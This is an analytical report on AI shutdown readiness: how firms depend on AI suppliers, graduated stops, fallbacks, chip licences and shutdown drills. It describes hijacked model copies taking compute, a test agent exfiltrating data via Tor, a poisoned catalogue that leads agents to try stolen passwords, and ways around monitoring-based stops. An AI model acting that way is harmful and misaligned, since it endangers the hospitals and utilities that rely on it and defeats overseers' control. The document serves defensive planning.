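In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms rated 62% of their AI uses low in "materiality" and 16% high. They based the ratings on the size of each use, such as the number of customers affected, and its importance to the firm's decisions and finances. By 2026, outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of the high-materiality ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). High-materiality systems are therefore more likely than others to be ones that another company can withdraw. Some of the supplied systems may run on the firm's own servers, though, and would keep working if the supplier's data centre closed.

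Materiality differs from dependence. An insurer might rate its pricing model as highly material and still manage without it for a week by using last week's prices. It might give a low rating to the assistant that resets staff passwords, then find that nobody can log in to the claims system when the assistant is down.

The effect of a shutdown also depends on the kind of AI banks use. In 2024 the most common technique was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and accounted for 32% of uses. A bank can run such a model on an ordinary server, so withdrawing a frontier model would not affect it. Transformers, the design behind chatbots, made up only 10%. But foundation models accounted for 17% of uses that year, and generative AI, a closely related category, accounted for 56% of reported systems in 2026. Banks' exposure to a frontier-model shutdown has therefore probably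 grown much faster than the rise from 75% to 86% suggests.

The figures on live control are more reassuring. Although 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, most of these agents only recommend actions to a person, who could probably decide without them, though more slowly. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. About two firms (2%) had broadly autonomous agents. That could still matter a great deal if one of them is very large, because the top ten respondents had 62% of the high-materiality systems.

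The US health department found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Hospitals commonly use it to estimate which inpatients are likely to get worse. Many of these models are small and unconnected to any frontier developer, so they would keep working if a chatbot's model were withdrawn, but not if the data centre that hosts the records were closed. The survey doesn't measure how many patients would be harmed if the predictions stopped and nurses went back to checking on patients at set times.

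The US government has examined the risks of AI in energy and transport, but it has not measured how much those sectors depend on AI. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the agencies' assessments of AI risk in each critical infrastructure sector. None of the assessments measured both how much harm a risk could do and how likely it was. They also dealt mainly with attacks and faulty AI, rather than the sudden loss of working AI. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that required agencies to repeat the assessments every year.

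### Guidance for control rooms

The main official advice on AI in industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies. Together, the nine agencies represent seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines.

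The agencies expect AI close to a plant's machinery to be mostly predictive models that learn from sensor readings, for example to spot a failing bearing. They expect large language models, the type behind chatbots, to be used usually in the business network, perhaps on data copied out of the plant. If that is right, withdrawing a frontier model today would disrupt planning and paperwork far more than the operation of machinery. But the agencies were giving examples of established and potential uses, and did not count how many plants have each one.

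Some predictive models run inside a controller on the site, where a cloud shutdown can't reach them. Other industrial devices have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and a utility could buy one without realising this. The agencies therefore advise operators to ask suppliers where their models run and whether the product works without constant cloud access. They also want the operator, rather than the supplier, to control when AI features are on. Six months before the US order to Anthropic, they warned that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments against a customer's interests.

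The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI adjusts the controls, they suggest safety thresholds or independent sensors that bring in a person.

Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA and its partners want operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, decide in advance when to revert to a system without AI, and write down how to bypass or replace the AI. A plant that has prepared properly for faulty AI has also done much of the preparation for an AI shutdown. At the water company, an older controller might take over whenever the model's chlorine dose strayed outside a set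 range, hold a fixed dose and call an engineer. If the controller also took over when the model sent no dose, the same arrangement would cover a shutdown.

The guidance sets no minimum time for which a plant must be able to run manually. The agencies share Sienicki and Sienicki's worry that staff will lose the skills to work without AI, and recommend training them to check its output against other evidence, including what they can see, hear and feel. This training would help an engineer recognise a fault, but a team that practises manual control for an hour each year may not be able to keep it up for a week.

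The agencies also give a fictional example of supporting work, in which a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. If its model stopped for several months, the company would have to go back to servicing generators on a fixed schedule, and some breakdowns would return.

All this advice is voluntary. It is good evidence of what a careful operator would do, but it is no evidence of how many operators do it.

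### How separate firms come to fail together

Suppose ten banks each use AI to screen payments, and each bank's system fails on one day in 100. If the banks have unrelated suppliers, at least five will fail together on about one day in 40 million. If all ten use the same supplier, they will all fail together on one day in 100. No bank could tell these cases apart by examining its own outages. Customers would notice the difference, because they can pay with another bank's card when only one bank fails.

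Real banks are somewhere between these extremes. In the 2026 survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported, up from 73% in 2024, and the three largest suppliers of model APIs for 54%, up from 44%. These figures count relationships rather than money or traffic, so they don't show how much work would stop. But the largest model supplier must have at least a third of that 54%, or 18%, so an order to withdraw all its models could affect nearly one in five of these relationships at once.

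A bank may also share a supplier without knowing it. Three software vendors can sell it three products that all call the same model, or that use different models in the same data centre. The AI Consortium, which the Bank of England and the FCA convene to discuss AI in finance, considered this in February 2026. Members noted that shared dependencies can make firms fail together even when their underlying models differ, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They also said firms may have little control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. A bank's map of its suppliers could therefore be out of date within weeks.

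Fallbacks can also fail together. Members of the AI Consortium discussed how the concentration of computing capacity and expertise could limit firms' ability to respond to a disruption. Suppose three developers each serve a third of the demand, and each could serve 20% more than it does now. If a government shuts down one of them, the other two can take on only 40% of its work. The other 60% would have nowhere to go, even if every customer had a sensible plan to switch. A hospital would need a contract that reserves capacity for it, or it would have to compete for capacity with less urgent uses, such as homework help.

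A shutdown that targets a capability makes this worse. The June 2026 order named two models, so Anthropic's customers could go back to older ones. A government worried about hacking might instead suspend every model above a certain level of skill, which would take away a bank's main supplier and its backup on the same day. Using several suppliers protects well against an outage or an order to one company, but much less well against a capability-based order.

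The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, has become more concerned. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that developments in frontier AI are deepening connections between financial firms through shared technologies and providers.

### Rules on critical third parties

Regulators traditionally supervised banks and left the banks to supervise their suppliers. That works badly when hundreds of banks depend on one supplier that none of them can inspect properly, so the European Union and Britain have created rules for suppliers whose failure could damage the financial system.

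The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they rely too much on one supplier, and prepare and test exit plans for services that support important functions. European regulators can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer.

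Britain's rules took effect the same month as the EU's. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. A designated supplier must map what its services depend on, test whether they could survive severe disruption, report major incidents, and plan for how a service would end. The mapping could reveal when a cloud company's product relies on someone else's model. In January 2026, however, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, and accused the regulators of waiting to see what happened with AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that accusation in April (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury agreed with the committee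 about the opportunities of adopting AI safely.

In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. It expects firms to stress-test their AI, maintain fallbacks and understand how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Many firms are far from meeting these expectations. In the regulators' survey, firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested exit plans. For high-materiality systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. A contract may entitle a firm to compensation after a failure, but it can't keep a model running if a government orders the supplier to withdraw it.

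Even a tested exit plan may be too slow. Firms often write these plans for an orderly move to a new supplier over several months, but in June the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes. These rules also cover only finance, so a model could be indispensable to ambulance services and still not be covered because few banks use it.

### What vendors have found

Companies that sell security software or cloud services also survey their customers' worries, and they have a commercial interest in finding serious ones. Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling access to sensitive data, asked 459 security and compliance professionals about AI agents. ITPro reports that 79% worked for organisations without a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted.

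The word "tested" matters because some of those organisations could probably stop an agent by revoking its credentials but have never tried. Even a much lower figure would be worrying. An organisation that can't stop its own agent has to ask its supplier or the model's developer to do it, and they may be able to do so only by cutting off other users too. Poor control inside organisations therefore makes overly broad shutdowns more likely.

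A survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells private email and storage, is less useful. It found that 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, an article about European firms' fear that the US government might cut off their cloud services. Proton would benefit if those firms switched to European suppliers, and a firm's worry about losing a service doesn't show that the firm depends on it.

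### The missing counts

None of these surveys counts how many hospital, power or payment functions would stop if a particular model stopped, or measures how long their fallbacks would last. Those numbers could reverse a decision about whether to withdraw a model. In the earlier hour-by-hour example, withdrawing the model was the better choice only while customers' four-hour backups lasted. With half-hour backups, it would have been the better choice for only 30 minutes.

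Since March 2025, British banks have had to show that they can keep each important service within an "impact tolerance", the longest disruption it can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. Regulators could build on this by asking which AI models each service needs and whether its fallback would last until normal service returned. The FCA has said that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses. These reports should gradually show how fallbacks perform in practice.

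Water companies and hospitals could answer similar questions about which model a function uses, where it runs, what would replace it, how long the replacement would last, and how soon people would come to harm without it. Many would have to ask their software suppliers which model they use. The answers would also be useful to an attacker, so a government would have to protect the details and publish only totals for each sector. It would not need to ask everybody. Officials would learn more about the effects of a shutdown from careful answers by fifty hospitals than from another survey asking thousands of firms whether they use AI.

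## Operating practice: graduated stops, fallbacks and tests

A developer that can only leave a model running or switch it off for everyone will sometimes find that both options are bad. Designers try to avoid that choice by preparing smaller stops in advance and arranging backups for whatever they stop. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out one of the first detailed public plans of this kind. The plan is based on how security teams respond to computer break-ins.

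### The 2023 plan

Their measures fall into five groups. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict one of its capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut it down. Less obvious options include reducing the amount of text the model handles at once, so that it loses track of a long plan, and stopping it from setting itself new goals. A developer can also keep an allowlist of customers who retain access when everyone else loses it.

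O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for severe measures. Staff learn to ignore an alarm that is often false, and if the alarm stops the model automatically, each false alarm cuts off customers needlessly.

In an invented example of a full shutdown, a model has been public for a week. Between 1am and 2am, about 15% of its replies have nothing to do with what users asked. A user has told one copy of the model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and that copy is hijacking other people's requests to get more computing power. When the share of replies that users mark as unsatisfactory passes 3%, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, who keep getting stray replies. By 5am the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader uses her authority under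 a written plan to shut the model down completely.

This story shows how a trigger can be less sensitive than it looks. People see only about a tenth of the stray replies, because other software uses the rest. Suppose everyone who sees one complains. If the developer counts complaints as a share of all replies, the figure is 1.5% in the first hour and reaches the 3% trigger only when 30% of replies are wrong. If the developer counts them as a share of the replies people saw, the alarm goes off almost at once.

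The plan works only for models whose developer controls access to them. O'Brien and colleagues also doubted that developers would use it once many services depended on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days, before many people could build anything on them. A developer that withdrew a model hospital software had used for two years would face angry customers and shareholders, and perhaps regulators who wanted the service back.

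In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Customers complained, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. The episode shows how quickly customers can get a withdrawal reversed, but not what OpenAI would do about a dangerous model, because the company was replacing a product rather than responding to an emergency.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest ways to make a stop less costly for the developer. Contracts could allow for emergency stops, so that developers don't restart too early to keep a promise of 99.9% uptime. Developers could also pool some of their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Such insurance might make developers less careful about what they release, so the club would have to inspect its members, which rival AI companies may not want.

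### What developers do now

Developers have adopted several of these measures. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, and in June 2026 the US government restored Mythos 5 through what amounted to an allowlist. The AI Kill Switch Act contains a similar range of steps. It is harder to tell whether developers require hospitals and utilities to keep fallbacks, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended, because most of the contracts between them are private.

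The smallest stop now in use covers a single conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions and can halt the conversation if it finds a possible problem. The model keeps working during the review, so an agent may already have sent a payment before the system halts the conversation. Automatic stopping also depends on how a customer's software keeps track of the conversation. With some methods, OpenAI can recognise when a stopped conversation continues and block it. Software that starts afresh at every step might otherwise bypass the stop unintentionally.

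OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. That standard is sensible for stopping one conversation, which the user can usually restart, but it would be a poor one for suspending a hospital's account.

OpenAI now requires this kind of monitoring in its own research whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. For its Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. The most severe alerts fall under the 30-minute rule, which makes a pause the default. The 30 minutes start when the system pages someone, so the rule doesn't limit how long a problem can go unnoticed.

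OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. In September its engineers were still developing it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that people were still making the decision. Removing the half-hour responders have to clear an alert would stop real attacks sooner but cause more unnecessary pauses. Suppose one severe alert in 20 is real, and responders can clear 14 of the 19 false ones in time. Under the present rule they pause work six times, five of them unnecessarily. An automatic system would pause it 20 times, 19 of them unnecessarily. An ambulance service probably couldn't tolerate the 14 extra pauses, though a research laboratory could.

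Anthropic has published figures for classifiers that block help with weapons such as nerve agents. In a test it reported in early 2025, 86% of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get round the model's safeguards succeeded without the classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a sample of ordinary traffic, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. These figures measure how well the classifiers block forbidden requests from people, not how often Anthropic would notice an AI agent misbehaving on its own.

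Even a good classifier justifies only a small stop. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and ten of them are dangerous. Classifiers with Anthropic's error rates would stop nine or ten of those and about 3,800 harmless ones. Most people can live with an occasional refused request. But if every refusal also suspended the account, the company would lock out thousands of innocent customers a day.

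Suspending the right accounts takes longer. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Over ten days, it banned their accounts as it found them. Other customers kept their service, but each ban could warn the hackers that they had been noticed. O'Brien and colleagues mention leaving an intruder alone for a while to learn its identity and aims. That makes sense for a slow human spy, but would be reckless against an agent that can read hundreds of passwords in an afternoon.

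Testers can stop more because they have no customers to cut off. On the morning of 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that in one run it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They then stopped all related tests, not just that run, and disabled some internal access. Earlier that month, OpenAI's responders had chosen a narrower stop and let the same kind of test resume after two days.

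On 20 August the NCSC published advice for organisations that run agents, which formal guidance will eventually replace. The advice includes a four-level scale of network restrictions, which Turner describes. At the lowest level, an agent can reach anything on the internet. At the highest, it has no outside connection and uses a model on the organisation's own machines. This makes the agent much easier to contain and protects the organisation from losing its model when someone else orders a shutdown. But the developer cannot withdraw that copy if it proves dangerous, so the organisation has to be able to stop it without the developer's help.

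### One emergency, step by step

Suppose a group of eight hospitals and a regional grid operator use the same model. The hospitals get it through a cloud company. They use it to turn doctors' dictation into notes, and an agent based on it orders drugs and supplies. The grid operator buys access directly from the developer and uses the model to sort security alerts and draft maintenance schedules for engineers to approve.

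At 02:10 the grid operator notices someone trying stolen passwords on its network and traces the attempts to the hospitals' ordering agent. The agent may be following instructions that an attacker hid in a supplier's catalogue, or the model may be misbehaving on its own. The grid operator can trace the agent this quickly only if the hospitals have made it identifiable. The NCSC suggests running agents from internet addresses that outsiders can look up, and adding identifying details to the messages the agents send. Hugging Face had no such information in July and didn't know whom to call.

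At 02:20 the developer limits a capability by turning off the web-browsing and code-running tools on its own servers for every customer. This doesn't stop the agent, because the hospitals' software also runs commands written by the model on the hospitals' own computers. The grid operator, however, loses the web searches it relies on to sort alerts. The developer could also reduce how much text the model can handle at once, which might disrupt the agent's planning. But any request over the new limit would then fail, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, and a patient's history can be very long.

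At 02:30 the hospitals' night technician revokes the agent's credentials. He can do this without waking a director only if the hospitals gave him the authority beforehand. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC had already told organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to halt the line. A mistaken pull stops production for a few minutes. A mistaken revocation could delay a drug order, but the technician could restore the agent within the hour.

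Revoking a key doesn't always close sessions that are already open, so the agent may keep some access after the technician acts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC counts those sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius" and recommends credentials that expire quickly. If credentials last 15 minutes, any that the technician overlooks will stop working by 02:45, provided the agent can't renew them. The hospitals could also route the agent's requests through a separate program that adds the credentials, so that the agent never holds any. The technician would then only need to turn off that program. If the agent shares a login with the pharmacy's stock system, though, revoking that login will stop the stock system too.

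The technician still has to stop the agent itself, and the NCSC's advice to cut three things makes sense here because each cut covers a weakness in the others. If he ends only the agent's process, other software may restart it automatically. Cutting its network access protects the grid operator even if the agent restarts, but it can still delete files on the hospital machine where it runs. Cutting its link to the model stops it from choosing new actions, but any script it has already started will keep running. He needs to make all three cuts and then look for scripts that are still running. That search will be much shorter if the hospitals followed the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access.

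By 02:50 the developer has found agents at two unrelated companies also trying stolen passwords. This raises the chance that the model is at fault, although all three agents may have read the same poisoned catalogue. OpenAI's rule would now call for a pause, since nobody has shown that the alert is false. But the rule covers "the relevant activity", and the responders still have to decide whether that means the three agents, everything that uses tools, or the whole model. Suppose they can't rule out a fault in the model, so they suspend it for everyone at 03:00.

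The hospitals' copy keeps running because it is on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company checks that the request is genuine and stops that copy at 03:40. If the developer had called at 02:20, when the outcome was still uncertain, the cloud company could have done this check in advance and stopped its copy at the same time as the developer. The suspension also leaves doctors at eight hospitals without dictation, and the grid operator without its alert sorting while someone may still be attacking its network.

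Both organisations switch to a fallback. The doctors type their notes and the pharmacists order by phone. The grid operator's security staff use a simple fixed-rule filter and have to read three times as many alerts. If the hospitals instead move the ordering agent to another company's model, they may move the problem too. Agents often keep notes between tasks, and those notes could contain an instruction from the poisoned catalogue, which the new model might follow. It is safer to start the replacement with an empty memory, even though this loses the record of which deliveries are late.

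Somebody should have warned the users before 03:00. Even ten minutes' warning would let a doctor save a half-finished note. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to contact safety-critical customers first, but the developer may not know who those customers are, because the hospitals' contract is with the cloud company. If the ordering agent handles the hospitals' supply inbox, it might also see an emailed warning before any person does. A phone call to a number that someone answers at night avoids both problems, but the developer has to collect those numbers in advance.

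By noon the developer has found the poisoned catalogue and thinks it explains all three cases. Under the 2023 plan, outsiders such as auditors should help test the model before it returns, and someone other than the engineers who want it back should approve the restart. Dictation can return first, because it needs no tools. The agents should return last, after staff have searched for accounts and scheduled jobs the agents left behind. The pharmacists also have to compare their phone orders with the agent's unfinished ones, or the hospitals may receive some drugs twice and others not at all.

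### Exempting hospitals and power companies

The developer could have spared the hospitals and the grid operator by keeping them on an allowlist. O'Brien and colleagues use exemptions in two of their three scenarios and reject them in the other.

Exemptions work best in the scenario where unknown people are using a model to run political and industrial attacks. The developer limits how many requests each customer can send in an hour, but exempts emergency services and energy companies that use the model for narrow tasks. The limit lasts for months, so the exemptions prevent a lot of harm. In the hijacked requests scenario, the exempt customers stay exposed for hours because the model itself is at fault. The security team learns what is going wrong from these customers' traffic, but a test account could have provided the same evidence without putting a hospital at risk.

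In the scenario without exemptions, someone leaks another company's powerful model, and its users find ways past the developer's filters. The developer considers keeping its trusted customers connected but decides that the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws its own model from everyone.

That risk grows quickly as the list gets longer. Suppose each exempt organisation has a 1% chance of having an intruder in its account, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has an intruder is 18% with 20 organisations on the list and 87% with 200. Every software supplier that serves a hospital will want to be on the list, and officials will find it hard to refuse.

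In the hypothetical emergency, the hijacked agent belonged to a hospital group. Exempting the whole group from the shutdown would have left the attacker connected while harmless customers lost service. Exempting particular functions would be better. Dictation could have continued safely, since the model only returns text for a doctor to check, while the ordering agent lost access along with the other customers. The hospitals would need separate accounts for the two functions, and the developer would need to know which account was used for each.

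A permanent exemption also removes much of the reason to pay for a fallback. An exemption that expires after 72 hours would give the hospitals time to switch to a fallback, but they could not assume they would never need one.

### Going back to an earlier model

An earlier model is the easiest fallback because the customer's software already works with it. Whether it is safe depends on why the new model is dangerous. If the new model is dangerous because it is much better at hacking, an older, weaker one may well be safe. If the new model deceives its operators, the older one may do the same, since developers often reuse data and training methods. In the scenario of the hijacked requests, the developer therefore keeps its earlier models off until it has tested them for the same behaviour.

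Customers would have nothing to use while those tests ran. Developers could do some of this testing sooner by keeping one older model ready as an official fallback and testing it for each new kind of misbehaviour they discover in a newer one. Because they can't test for a flaw nobody has thought of, the second fallback for essential functions should be ordinary software or people.

A fallback model from another developer adds variety, but some attacks work on many models. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, officials meet urgently after the leak to decide whether other companies' models should come off the market too. If those models were withdrawn, a hospital that had switched to one of them an hour earlier would have to switch again.

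They also warn that relying on a fallback can be worse than limiting the use of AI in the first place. Their example is the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, where nobody should have to depend on a backup working. A hospital might likewise keep frontier models out of its ventilator controls. It would lose whatever benefit the models offered, but an AI shutdown order could not then stop the ventilators.

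### Licences for chips

None of these measures reaches a copy of the model on a stranger's computer, but chip licences might. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie described a design in which an AI chip needs a digitally signed licence that allows a limited amount of computing. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops working properly until its owner installs a new licence. To carry out a shutdown, whoever signs the licences stops signing them. No one has to find the chip or send it a command, so this could work against an open-weight model or an agent that has rented servers under a false name.

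Stopping chips by refusing to renew their licences would be slow. Suppose each licence covers 30 days of normal use and renewal dates are spread evenly through the month. If the authority stopped signing today, about a thirtieth of the chips would stop each day, and the average chip would run for another 15 days. A dangerous agent could do a great deal in that time. One-day licences would stop every chip within 24 hours, but a day-long failure of the signing system would then also stop every chip, compared with about 3% of them under 30-day licences.

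The licence also doesn't show what a chip is doing. A chip that runs a rogue agent today might have run a hospital's dictation yesterday. In the hardest cases, the authority doesn't know who has the dangerous copy, so it can't rely on refusing licences only to suspicious owners. It would have to stop whole classes of chips, including those in the hospital's own server room that run its fallback. Exempting the hospital's chips would make them a target for theft.

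Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, rejected built-in kill switches in August 2025, arguing that they would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, because Chinese officials had just questioned it about possible backdoors in chips it wanted to sell in China. The technical argument is still good, because an attacker could keep forbidden chips running by stealing the key used to sign licences, or shut down legitimate chips by blocking the delivery of new licences.

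Licences also wouldn't stop the many chips already in use that can't enforce them, so they are better suited to a long halt, such as the one Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare for, than to an attack that starts at 02:10.

### Drills and independent tests

A written plan for a stop may have flaws that appear only when someone carries it out. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to train their responders with the plan. The US agency CISA has organised tabletop exercises on AI security incidents, in which people talk through an invented incident. The first, in June 2024, brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia, and a larger one followed in San Francisco that September. Participants in such an exercise can discover that two agencies each expect the other to call the cloud company, but they would have to run a shutdown command to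 discover that it misses a third of the servers.

In its August plans, OpenAI promises continuous simulated attacks on the barriers around its models. These attacks test whether an agent can get out. A shutdown test would measure how long staff take to stop an agent that has already got out, and whether they find all its copies. Tests of whether models resist shutdown don't measure this either, because even a perfectly obedient model is hard to stop if nobody knows where its copies are.

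Developers may avoid realistic tests for fear of cutting off customers, but other industries have found ways to limit the disruption. Emergency valves in chemical plants can stick after years without moving, so engineers often test one by closing it only 10% or 20% of the way. This checks that the valve can move while letting the flow continue. An AI developer could likewise shut down one small group of servers, send its customers to other machines, and check that none of the servers restart. A partial test can still miss faults. The valve may jam at 50%, and a command that works on ten servers may overload the control system when sent to ten thousand.

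Netflix went further and built a program, Chaos Monkey, that switches off some of its working servers at random, normally during office hours, when engineers are around to fix whatever breaks. The NCSC similarly suggests that organisations first run agents in office hours and move to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Once a stop works at 11am with the whole team present, operators should test it at 3am with one technician on duty.

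Hospitals and utilities also need to test whether they can work without the model. Many hospitals already use paper while engineers update their record systems. During one of these updates, they could turn off AI dictation in one department for a full shift and count the notes doctors hadn't finished by the end. An hour would be too short, because the backlog would have barely begun to build. The grid operator could run its simple filter alongside the model for a week and compare which alerts each missed, without turning anything off.

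It is also hard to verify that a stop is complete. The developer can check that its servers have stopped answering and that their power use has fallen, but those checks cover only the servers it knows about. OpenAI found the last checkpoint of its research model four days after stopping all work on the main model. An independent tester could make the search more realistic by placing harmless agents in several accounts, at the developer and at the cloud companies that resell its model, without telling the response team where they are. After asking the team to stop them all, the tester would record the time and count the agents still running an hour later. The exercise would also show how many ordinary customers the team had cut off.
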